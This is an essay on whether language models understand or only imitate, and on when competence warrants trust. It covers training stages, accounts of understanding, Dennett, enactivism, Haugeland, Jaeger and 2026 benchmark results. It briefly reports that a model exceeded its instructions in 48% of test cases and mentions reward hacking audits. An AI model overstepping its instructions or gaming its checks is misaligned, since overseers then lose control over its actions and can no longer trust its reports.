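# Whether language models understand or only imitate, and how far people trust their competence

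## How language models are made, and what competence, understanding and trust mean

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand what they write or only imitate people who do. Roughly half of the language-processing specialists surveyed in 2022 said that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The dispute also matters in practice, because people act on what the models produce.

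Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up column C only in the rows where column B contains the word "paid". The chatbot returns =SUMIF(B2:B40,"paid",C2:C40). She pastes it in, and the total matches the one she worked out by hand. A friend who is watching says the chatbot "doesn't understand a word" of it.

The friend is not disputing the formula. On one reading the remark is about what went on inside the system, or failed to go on, while it produced the formula, and true or false it leaves the total where it was. On another reading it is a prediction: something that does not understand will sooner or later go wrong on a request that looks much like this one, and nobody will notice. Only the prediction gives the bookkeeper a reason to behave differently, and it matters most for answers that she cannot check. For this formula it changes very little. If tomorrow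 she asks how to treat a customer's deposit for tax, it may change a good deal. (Some writers go further and hold that a system without understanding cannot be competent at all.)

### How developers make a language model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. As the example suggests, tokens need not match the meaningful parts of a word. The model's network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values, and revises that vector layer by layer based on the other tokens. The vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the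 sport, then lose traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the passage. The operation that lets one token's vector draw on the others is called attention, and the network design built around it is called the transformer.

At the end of this process, every token in the vocabulary has a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the line "To be or not to" as an example. With made-up figures and only three candidates, the model might assign 0.90 to "be", 0.07 to "see" and 0.03 to "go". The penalty for the prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next in the training data. Here that token is "be", so the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If the model had assigned "be" only 0.20, the loss would have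 been about 1.61. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

When the finished model writes, software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. If the software always picks the likeliest token, it writes "be" every time. If it draws at random, it writes "see" in 7 cases out of 100. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which lowers "see" to about 6 in 1,000. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the sample a user sees, such as the one the bookkeeper saw.

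Pretraining is training on next-token prediction over a huge general collection of text, and it takes most of the computing power. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole procedure for a family of openly released models. The largest has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. The team's own data pipelines, rather than people, produced about 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining text. A further stage trained the model on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and added records of software agents carrying out tasks. It also increased the amount of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

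Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the bookkeeper's request, it might continue with another question of the same kind, as if the text came from a forum. Developers therefore train it on requests paired with good responses, and often also on people's rankings of alternative responses, which makes the preferred kinds of answer more probable. Lin points out that instruction training alters the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so it changes the underlying model and not just its style of answering.

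Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task, often writing out intermediate steps first. The checking program, called the verifier, scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. For a spreadsheet task, the verifier could run the formula and compare totals. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate versions in this way for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. The versions acted in settings such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. The team then merged the versions' weights into a single model and finished by training it on demonstrations again.

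At the reinforcement stage, an answer is rewarded if its outcome passes a check, even if it resembles nothing a person has written. An answer can also pass without the model having done the task properly, which is called reward hacking, and the K2 Team audited its models for it. So "it only predicts the next word" is true of each step of the output but is a poor summary of the system. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for treating the description of each step as a summary of the whole system. Doing so leaves out the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does. Their criticism removes an argument against reasoning or understanding in language models, but evidence for either has to come from studying the trained models.

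### What the products of 2026 add

The bookkeeper's chatbot is a model surrounded by a good deal of other software, which Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model, passes the model's requests to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, adds the results to the text, and calls the model again until the task is finished. A system that runs this loop without a person guiding each step is an agent. Many current models also process images and sound, which developers also convert into tokens. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so when a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, the product has stored some text and put it back into the prompt.

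The additions can matter more than the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Asking whether it understood more genomics with the databases hardly makes sense until we say what "it" refers to. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend specifying both the system S and the target T when asking whether S understands T. S might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with its tools, or the model together with the person prompting it. In the friend's question, "it" could mean any of these, and "a word" could mean English or spreadsheets.

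Several well-known arguments against understanding assume a model that receives only text. But an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think that this weakens such arguments, but they qualify the point heavily. The feedback reaches the model mostly as more text. It changes the weights only if developers later train on the record, and the model cannot die or hurt itself through a mistake in any meaningful sense. To their knowledge, no one has tested whether acting in this way changes the model's internal representations. The older arguments therefore need restating for agents, and some may still hold.

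### Competence, performance and imitation

Performance is what a system does on a given occasion or test, while competence is the capacity to succeed reliably at a kind of task, including new cases. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt². On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But EQUATION has the broader competence, since it can handle times that aren't in the table. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds and somebody asks about 2.5, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing.

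Real tests can mislead in the same way. Millière and Buckner mention models whose training data included the test questions, and models that relied on a surface pattern that happened to match the right answers. A model that has the skill can also fail a test because of an unrelated obstacle. One correct total is therefore weak evidence of the chatbot's competence with formulas. The bookkeeper would learn more by adding a second condition or leaving some of the cells blank.

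Imitation means reproducing the outward form of a skilled act without having the skill. An actor playing a surgeon may hold the scalpel correctly and speak medically sound lines written by a real surgeon, but he could not operate on a patient or carry on once the script ran out. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" see them in roughly the same way, as systems that can produce correct text without the skill it appears to show.

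### Reliance and trust

Trust is an attitude of confidence that makes a person willing to depend on someone or something. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. People often rely on systems they trust, but they can do either without the other. A clerk may rely on a chatbot she doesn't trust because her employer insists on it. A bookkeeper may trust the chatbot completely but still add up the column by hand out of habit, and so barely rely on it.

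People use understanding to decide whom to depend on. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, treat competence as a property of behaviour and understanding as a property of how a mind is organised. They suggest that the concept of understanding took hold as a proxy for robust competence, which is hard to observe because people usually see only a few past performances under routine conditions. It is quicker to probe whether someone understands. For example, an examiner cannot watch a pilot handle every emergency, but can learn a lot by asking her why an aircraft stalls.

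The friend's remark reverses this inference, going from a lack of understanding to a lack of dependable competence. That is sensible when judging people, but it is sensible for chatbots only if the same signs accompany the same skills in them, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person able to give the definition would. A good explanation from a chatbot is thus weaker evidence of skill than the same explanation from a colleague. A poor explanation would not prove incompetence either, because Queloz and Beckmann allow for "opaque understanding", in which a system predicts very well by means too complicated for people to follow.

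### Accounts of understanding

There are at least five current accounts of what understanding is, and they differ on what the chatbot would need in order to understand the formula.

According to the behavioural account, understanding something means doing the right things across a suitable range of cases. Chen and colleagues call such accounts ability-based and connect them with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. If the chatbot handles conditional sums properly in both new and familiar spreadsheets, then on this account it understands them, and there is nothing more to discover about whether it does. EQUATION passes this kind of test, but LOOK-UP fails once the questions go beyond the table.

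On the representational account, judging whether a system understands requires examining its internal workings, because two systems could give identical answers but reach them differently. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, has stable links to that target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that present systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when its output comes from internal circuitry that is sound for the task. The same model may have several different sets of circuits that can perform the task.

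A third group of philosophers and scientists requires grounding, a connection between the words or internal states and the things they are about. Chen and colleagues treat grounding as a condition that could be added to either of the accounts just described. In their example, an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Language models have a similar connection through the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that a proper connection needs senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. Machine-generated training data can improve a model's performance while weakening its link to the world.

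Enactive theorists in cognitive science tie understanding to life. A living system continuously makes and maintains its own parts and boundary, a process called autopoiesis, and it can fail at this and die. Its surroundings therefore matter to it, and it evaluates them by what they mean for its survival, which enactive theorists call sense-making. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has something at stake, unlike a chatbot that returns a wrong formula.

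Finally, some people think that understanding, or at least some of it, requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word perfectly well but lacks the experience. Philosophers disagree about how far such cases generalise, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

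What the friend's remark means for the bookkeeper depends on what the friend means by understanding. If understanding is an ability, the remark implies that the chatbot will fail at related tasks, and she can test this by giving it some. If understanding lies in the chatbot's internal workings, the remark gives her a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the outputs are wrong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, for instance, treats understanding as a reason to trust outputs within the scope of the task, but one that other evidence can override. If understanding requires a living body or conscious experience, the friend may be right and the next formula may still be correct, unless there is a further argument that getting formulas right depends on life or consciousness.

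## Whether competence requires understanding

The bookkeeper's friend made a remark, not an argument, but people who share the friend's view often have an argument behind it. Its general form is this:

1. Competence requires understanding.
2. Understanding requires X, where X is life, consciousness, contact with the world, or something more than imitation.
3. Language models lack X.
4. So language models are not competent.

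The conclusion follows from the premises. Most of the published dispute is about premises 2 and 3, and each candidate for X needs its own discussion. This section tests premise 1, which gets less attention although the rest of the argument depends on it. If a system can be competent without understanding, proving that chatbots understand nothing would not show that they are incompetent.

People also use premise 1 in the opposite direction. Someone who accepts it and is convinced that a model is competent has to conclude that the model understands, and therefore that either the model has X or understanding does not require X. Enthusiasts and sceptics may therefore share the premise and differ only in whether they start from the model's competence or from its lack of X.

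### Three readings of "competent"

Sometimes "competent" means only that something nearly always gets the right result in the conditions where people normally use it. On this reading premise 1 is false, because even a pocket calculator divides reliably without understanding division. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Stratos Idreos describes a network that learns to detect tumours from hundreds of medical images with and without tumours, and that might find tumours doctors would miss. Idreos expects specialised models to help identify cures for rare diseases even if the models don't know what a disease is.

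A defender of premise 1 may reply that a calculator isn't really competent, because a competent agent copes when the task changes. The definition of competence in the previous section already included this ability to carry success over to new cases. Whether premise 1 is true on this reading depends on the account of understanding. On the behavioural account, carrying a skill over to a suitable range of new cases is understanding. Premise 1 is then true by definition, but X can no longer be life or consciousness, so the argument fails at premise 2. On the representational account, premise 1 is a reasonable hypothesis, since a system that had only stored answers would eventually meet a case they didn't cover. But if understanding requires a living body or conscious experience, premise 1 amounts to a prediction that nothing lifeless or unconscious will carry a skill over to new cases, and test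 results can refute that prediction.

When we call an accountant or a doctor competent, we usually mean something more demanding, that they can answer for their judgement. If the bookkeeper asks how to treat the customer's deposit for tax, a competent adviser recommends a treatment and explains why. She notices if the contract makes the case unusual, declines to guess when facts are missing, and takes responsibility if she is wrong. Premise 1 is most plausible for this kind of competence, because it is hard to see how anyone could defend a judgement without understanding it. But the conclusion is then only that a language model cannot fill the adviser's role. The model may still give the right tax treatment for the deposit. Lin similarly separates task competence from agency, and recommends asking which concrete tasks a system reliably performs and what agency people attribute to it.

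I suspect much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these readings. A reader can easily accept premise 1 with a doctor in mind and then apply the conclusion to a spreadsheet formula.

### What right and wrong answers are evidence of

The distinction between competence and performance comes from cognitive science, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces it to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". In that tradition, competence is a kind of knowledge, but applying this definition to machines would beg the question. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, therefore define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

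A system can succeed for the wrong reason. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. The model, which was built for the experiment and was not a chatbot, produced accurate routes 99% of the time. But Harvard Gazette reports that when they tried to assemble a map of the city from its output, the map contained invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes through the grid. The model's directions would have been good enough for an ordinary trip, but the impossible map is a reason to worry about what the model would do if a street were closed.

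A system can also fail at a task it has the ability to do. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop their favourite toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar case with language models. One group of researchers found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Another researcher, Lampinen, noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received none. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

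This sort of reasoning could excuse every failure. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as external only if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test. That isn't always easy to decide. Language models do well on puzzles in which they continue a pattern of letters, but worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models do unreliably without a tool such as a code interpreter. Whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it depends partly on how one defines "analogy".

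A better safeguard, when possible, is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, and Firestone takes this as support for the view that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

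A wrong answer does the bookkeeper the same harm whatever caused it. The distinction matters to her only if she can do something about the cause, for instance by giving the chatbot an example or turning on a tool.

### Dennett's competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected premise 1 on general grounds. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which has a similar outline. Gaudí had drawings and reasons for what was in them, whereas no termite has a plan of the mound. Each termite responds to what is around it, and together they build a structure that shelters the colony. There are good reasons for the mound's design, but nothing had to understand them, because colonies that built worse mounds left fewer descendants. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension"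 and thought computers were another example, since they do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

Dennett also held that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences. If that is right, premise 1 has the dependence backwards, because a creature understands once it has enough competences of the right kinds, such as the ability to monitor and correct its own work.

One objection is that natural selection guarantees a competence only for the conditions in which it was selected. Dennett himself often discussed a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, in some accounts dozens of times. Some wasps stop after a few rounds, so those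 accounts are probably exaggerated. A defender of premise 1 can thus concede that termites are competent without comprehension and still insist that a creature needs comprehension when conditions change.

I think this objection succeeds against the termite example but doesn't rescue premise 1. The example shows that reliable success doesn't require comprehension, but it leaves open whether applying a skill to new cases requires it. Training plays a role for language models similar to that of selection, so the question is how well they perform on tasks their training didn't cover.

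### The record in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games, is meant to test this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys to press. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes automated checks that up to a million random moves would not beat any level after the first. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

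When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result with the standard setup, 81.2%.

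The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The earlier results look like failure despite ability, and in this case the researchers removed the obstacle and tested again.

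*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the adapter. The model scored 62.7% without it, but nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter supplies knowledge of the games, and a person who forgot after every move why she had made it would play badly too. The difference in setups is a more serious problem for comparisons between companies. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that he can accept different setups "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

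The foundation believes that leading models trained on many tasks resembling the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one such task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Similar practice may explain some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, although the official scores come from games that the foundation has not published. Even so, a rise from below 1% to 81.2% in about eight months, on games with undisclosed rules, is hard to reconcile with the prediction that lifeless or unconscious systems cannot carry skills over to new cases. Anyone who keeps that prediction would have to say that the models have come to life or become conscious, which gives up premise 3.

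The most famous successes are in mathematics. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Relying on a machine is easier to justify for proofs, because other people or a program can check them.

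Results on office work are more mixed. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model does knowledge work by operating a computer. The announcement also describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes further than its instructions allow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the conjecture about networks, went further than allowed 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, while Astra never did.

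A model that had settled a long-standing mathematical problem also overstepped its instructions in nearly half of the test cases. A sceptic might say that anything that understood its instructions would know their limits, while an enthusiast might say that settling such a problem requires understanding some mathematics.

Both inferences go too far if they extend to the model's abilities in general. They then assume that a single capacity, understanding, underlies success at all these tasks, so that we can predict performance on one from performance on another. This is a decent rule of thumb for people, since someone who can do graduate mathematics can generally follow an instruction to leave a folder alone. But we have little reason to expect it to hold for a system that acquired its skills so differently. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's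 category of "savant" AI, which is far beyond people in some areas and far below them in others. If that describes current models, a botched office task doesn't make the proof a fluke, and the proof is no reason to trust the model with the office task.

The failures also have different causes. A model that fails at a task on a computer might have misread the screen, lost track of a long job, or not known how the program works. One could test whether it misread the screen by repeating the task with a written description of the screen. Whatever the cause, the user still has a wrongly completed form, and if competence means reliable success, only the error rate matters.

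### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say that the evidence for human-level intelligence is already clear. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, explains that they look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single decisive test, as we do when we judge one another. The least demanding level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. According to the comment, leading models had reached both levels. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve and which the researchers do not consider necessary for general intelligence.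 The Riemann proof arguably belongs at this level.

I find the comparison with people partly persuasive. We judge a colleague intelligent without inspecting her brain, and it would be odd to demand more of a machine just because it is a machine. But when we judge a colleague, we can rely on what we know about which human abilities go together, and we lack that knowledge about models. The comment is also about intelligence, so one could accept its conclusion and still deny that models understand in the sense that requires life or experience.

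In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison is unfair because we don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, whereas we know that language models produce it through statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci holds that this mechanism explains what the models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence. I don't think this works, because knowing the training objective does not tell us how a trained model solved a particular game, which is the reason Millière and Buckner gave against the redescription fallacy. The same standard would also imply that if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, we would no longer need to call one another intelligent, even though people would be as able as before.

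Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a stronger reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility in unfamiliar conditions, because developers can train for benchmarks. Part of their case has aged badly. They discount AI's mathematical results partly because some of the problems, from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, may have stayed open because they were obscure, an explanation that doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

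Their evidence about judgement is harder to dismiss. In an experiment published in 2025, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict. The models tended to classify the source confidently anyway, even when the material they received explicitly described the evidence as uncertain. Newer models may do better. But this is a failure of the judgement we expect from someone who can take responsibility for an opinion, and it wouldn't show up in a score that counts only correct verdicts. If the bookkeeper's chatbot behaves the same way, it will sound as sure about the deposit as about the formula, even though she can check only the formula.

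## The argument that only living things can understand or act

Life is one candidate for X. The bookkeeper's friend might say that the chatbot doesn't understand the formula because it has nothing at stake. It cannot go hungry or die, and it loses nothing when the total is wrong. Philosophers and biologists, many of them in the enactive tradition, have developed this thought into an argument:

1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps making itself.
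2. So things in its surroundings matter to it.
3. So it has goals of its own and a point of view.
4. Meaning and agency require such goals and such a point of view.
5. A program has neither.
6. So a program understands nothing and does nothing.

Competence doesn't appear anywhere in this argument, so the chatbot could understand nothing, as step 6 says, and still get formulas right.

The argument also has a gap. Steps 1 to 3 describe how a living thing might come to have a point of view. Even if they are right, they show only that self-production is one way to get a point of view, while step 5 requires it to be the only way.

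### From self-production to sense-making

Step 1 comes from the theory of autopoiesis, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how autopoiesis works in a single free-living cell. The cell's metabolism produces proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes and the membranes assemble only if the chemical conditions inside the cell are right. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain those conditions by letting nutrients in and waste out. Each process supplies something the others need, so if one stops for long, the cell falls apart.

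The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism must keep working to stay alive but has some freedom in how it does so, a condition he called "needful freedom". Later enactive writers speak of precariousness, the constant risk that the organism will disintegrate. A program faces no comparable risk, because people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs.

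Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson connected precariousness to meaning with the example of bacteria in water that has more sugar in some places than in others. A bacterium tumbles about until it happens to face towards more sugar, and then it swims forward. What it senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses. The sugar would be in the water even without bacteria, but it is food only for something with a metabolism that can use it. In a passage quoted in *Living Systems* (Villalobos and Ward, 2015), Thompson concludes that the bacterium's surroundings have a "surplus of significance" compared with their physics and chemistry. This is sense-making in its simplest form, and enactive theorists believe that human minds developed from it.

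Self-production alone doesn't explain why one direction should be better than another for the bacterium. A cell that is still making itself is alive, whether it is thriving or nearly starved. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added the condition of adaptivity. When an adaptive system drifts towards the limit of what it can survive, it changes its behaviour in a way that tends to keep it from crossing that limit. A bacterium that changes course when the sugar thins out, before it starves, is adaptive in this sense.

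### Does anything matter to a bacterium?

Villalobos and Ward use Maturana's theory to object to steps 2 and 3. Maturana helped invent the concept of autopoiesis, but he didn't think autopoiesis gave organisms purposes.

Thompson contrasts a living cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. For Maturana, however, every physical system determines its own behaviour. Pressing the button on a tape recorder starts the music, but the recorder's structure determines what happens next. Self-determination in this sense doesn't distinguish cells from machines.

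That leaves the circular organisation of living things. Villalobos and Ward point out that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning and doesn't point anywhere. The bacterium's loop of sensing and moving runs through both the cell and the water, and nothing in the loop marks out the sugar as the goal. An observer sees the bacterium as heading for the sugar, but Villalobos and Ward think this direction reflects the observer's point of view.

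The fact that the bacterium responds to sugar and ignores other things also doesn't show that sugar is valuable to it. A candle flame depends on oxygen and makes no use of argon, but nobody concludes that oxygen is valuable to the flame. Circular organisation and selective response might together produce a point of view, but enactive theorists would then need to explain how. Villalobos and Ward don't rule this out, and they allow that there may be other reasons to attribute purposes to organisms.

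An enactive theorist can reply that a flame doesn't build its own wick and does nothing to save itself when the oxygen runs low. This answers the candle example, but it relies heavily on adaptivity, which has its own difficulty. In *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how a simple organism evaluates its condition. If a blind chemical mechanism is enough, one could describe the evaluation as a computation, and it's unclear why a machine couldn't do the same. If the mechanism needs a further act of evaluation, that act needs a mechanism too, and the explanation never ends.

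A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when the battery is low already does something like the mechanical version. Most enactive theorists would exclude it because it doesn't produce itself. But then they need to explain how self-production turns a mechanical response into an evaluation, which is the explanation Villalobos and Ward asked for.

Some enactive theorists have given up this part of the argument. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, deny that simple organisms evaluate anything or create meaning. On their view, a fly can avoid an obstacle because evolution has tuned its behaviour to obstacles, even though the obstacle means nothing to the fly. If they are right, being alive doesn't guarantee meaning, and step 2 fails for the simple organisms meant to illustrate it.

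Part of the appeal of steps 2 and 3 comes from a separate argument, which Villalobos and Ward trace to Jonas. It says that we know from our own experience of being alive that we have purposes and that things matter to us, and that we have no reason to assume other living things are different. This is fairly persuasive for a dog and much less so for a bacterium. It also gives no reason to deny a point of view to things that aren't alive.

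### Haugeland on machines that don't care

John Haugeland, a philosopher who wasn't mainly concerned with biology, supports step 4. In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay, *The Prospects for AI*, set out his supporting examples.

In one of them, a friend of Haugeland's had a white rat that usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly" she let down her jeans, pulled out the rat and won a round of applause. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing,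 and that only a being with a sense of itself, and of how that self can be awkwardly compromised, could do so.

Haugeland's argument was partly a prediction about performance, since it implied that a machine without a sense of self would choose the wrong word. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, acknowledges that today's language models meet the kinds of language challenge Haugeland described. But Lemelin thinks this makes the argument more relevant, because caring was always a condition of understanding, not one more skill. On this reading, a person and a model that both write the right German word are engaged in different kinds of activity, because the person's caring shapes the translation from the start rather than adding feeling to an ability they share.

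Lemelin's version is consistent, but under it the example no longer works as a test. If a model can choose "bashful" every time without understanding embarrassment, nobody can use the need for understanding to predict how it will translate, so a publisher deciding whether to use the model would still have to check its German.

Haugeland's later work requires a more demanding kind of caring. In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he tells Costas Pagondiotis that someone who didn't care whether theory and observation agree couldn't be a scientist. Sometimes, when every attempt to remove a conflict between them has failed, a scientist must also face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland held that a capacity for this sort of responsibility is necessary for what he called original intentionality, which is being about something without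 depending on anyone else to make it so. A map lacks original intentionality because it is about a city only when people use it that way.

The bacterium is alive but fails this test, because it takes no responsibility for its beliefs, if it has any. Haugeland thought that, as far as anyone knows, only humans can take such responsibility. He was also confident that computational machines couldn't, since they cannot refuse to run the program with the highest priority. His reasons therefore support the claim that models lack understanding, but not the claim that being alive provides it. People who combine Jonas's argument with Haugeland's get a stronger conclusion about machines, but they must also conclude that most living things lack understanding.

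### Jaeger's three contrasts

Jaeger offers a more direct defence of step 5, by comparing organisms with algorithms in three respects.

Jaeger argues that organisms manufacture themselves, which gives them a goal nobody assigned to them, staying alive, whereas an algorithm works towards a target that somebody else supplied, such as completing a piece of text. He accepts that software can choose between tasks without supervision, but says it always does so on behalf of a person or an organisation. "An algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive", he writes. He doesn't rule out artificial agents altogether. Programs can simulate self-producing systems, although he expects such simulations to remain incomplete, and he thinks that artificial general intelligence, if it is ever achieved, will come from a biological laboratory.

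Organisms are also embodied in a way that computers are not. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the enzymes that read them, but those enzymes work only once they have folded into the right shape. The folding depends on chemical conditions throughout the cell, which the genes do not encode. Jaeger thinks that putting a program into a robot makes no difference, because its contact with the world still runs through sensors and motors that people designed.

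Jaeger describes the remaining contrast in terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. An algorithm operates in a small world, where everything is explicit and every problem has a starting state, a target state and a definite set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is and which facts are relevant. He argues that no algorithm can do this in general. To limit its search, it would first have to identify what is relevant, but that is another problem that needs a limited search, and so on without end.

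These differences are real, but it is less clear that meaning depends on them. A person with a cochlear implant hears through hardware that engineers designed, and she understands what she hears. Jaeger could correctly answer that she grew the rest of her body herself, but he would still need to explain why understanding depends on where the parts came from. The contrast between large and small worlds is easier to assess, because it has consequences for what algorithms can do.

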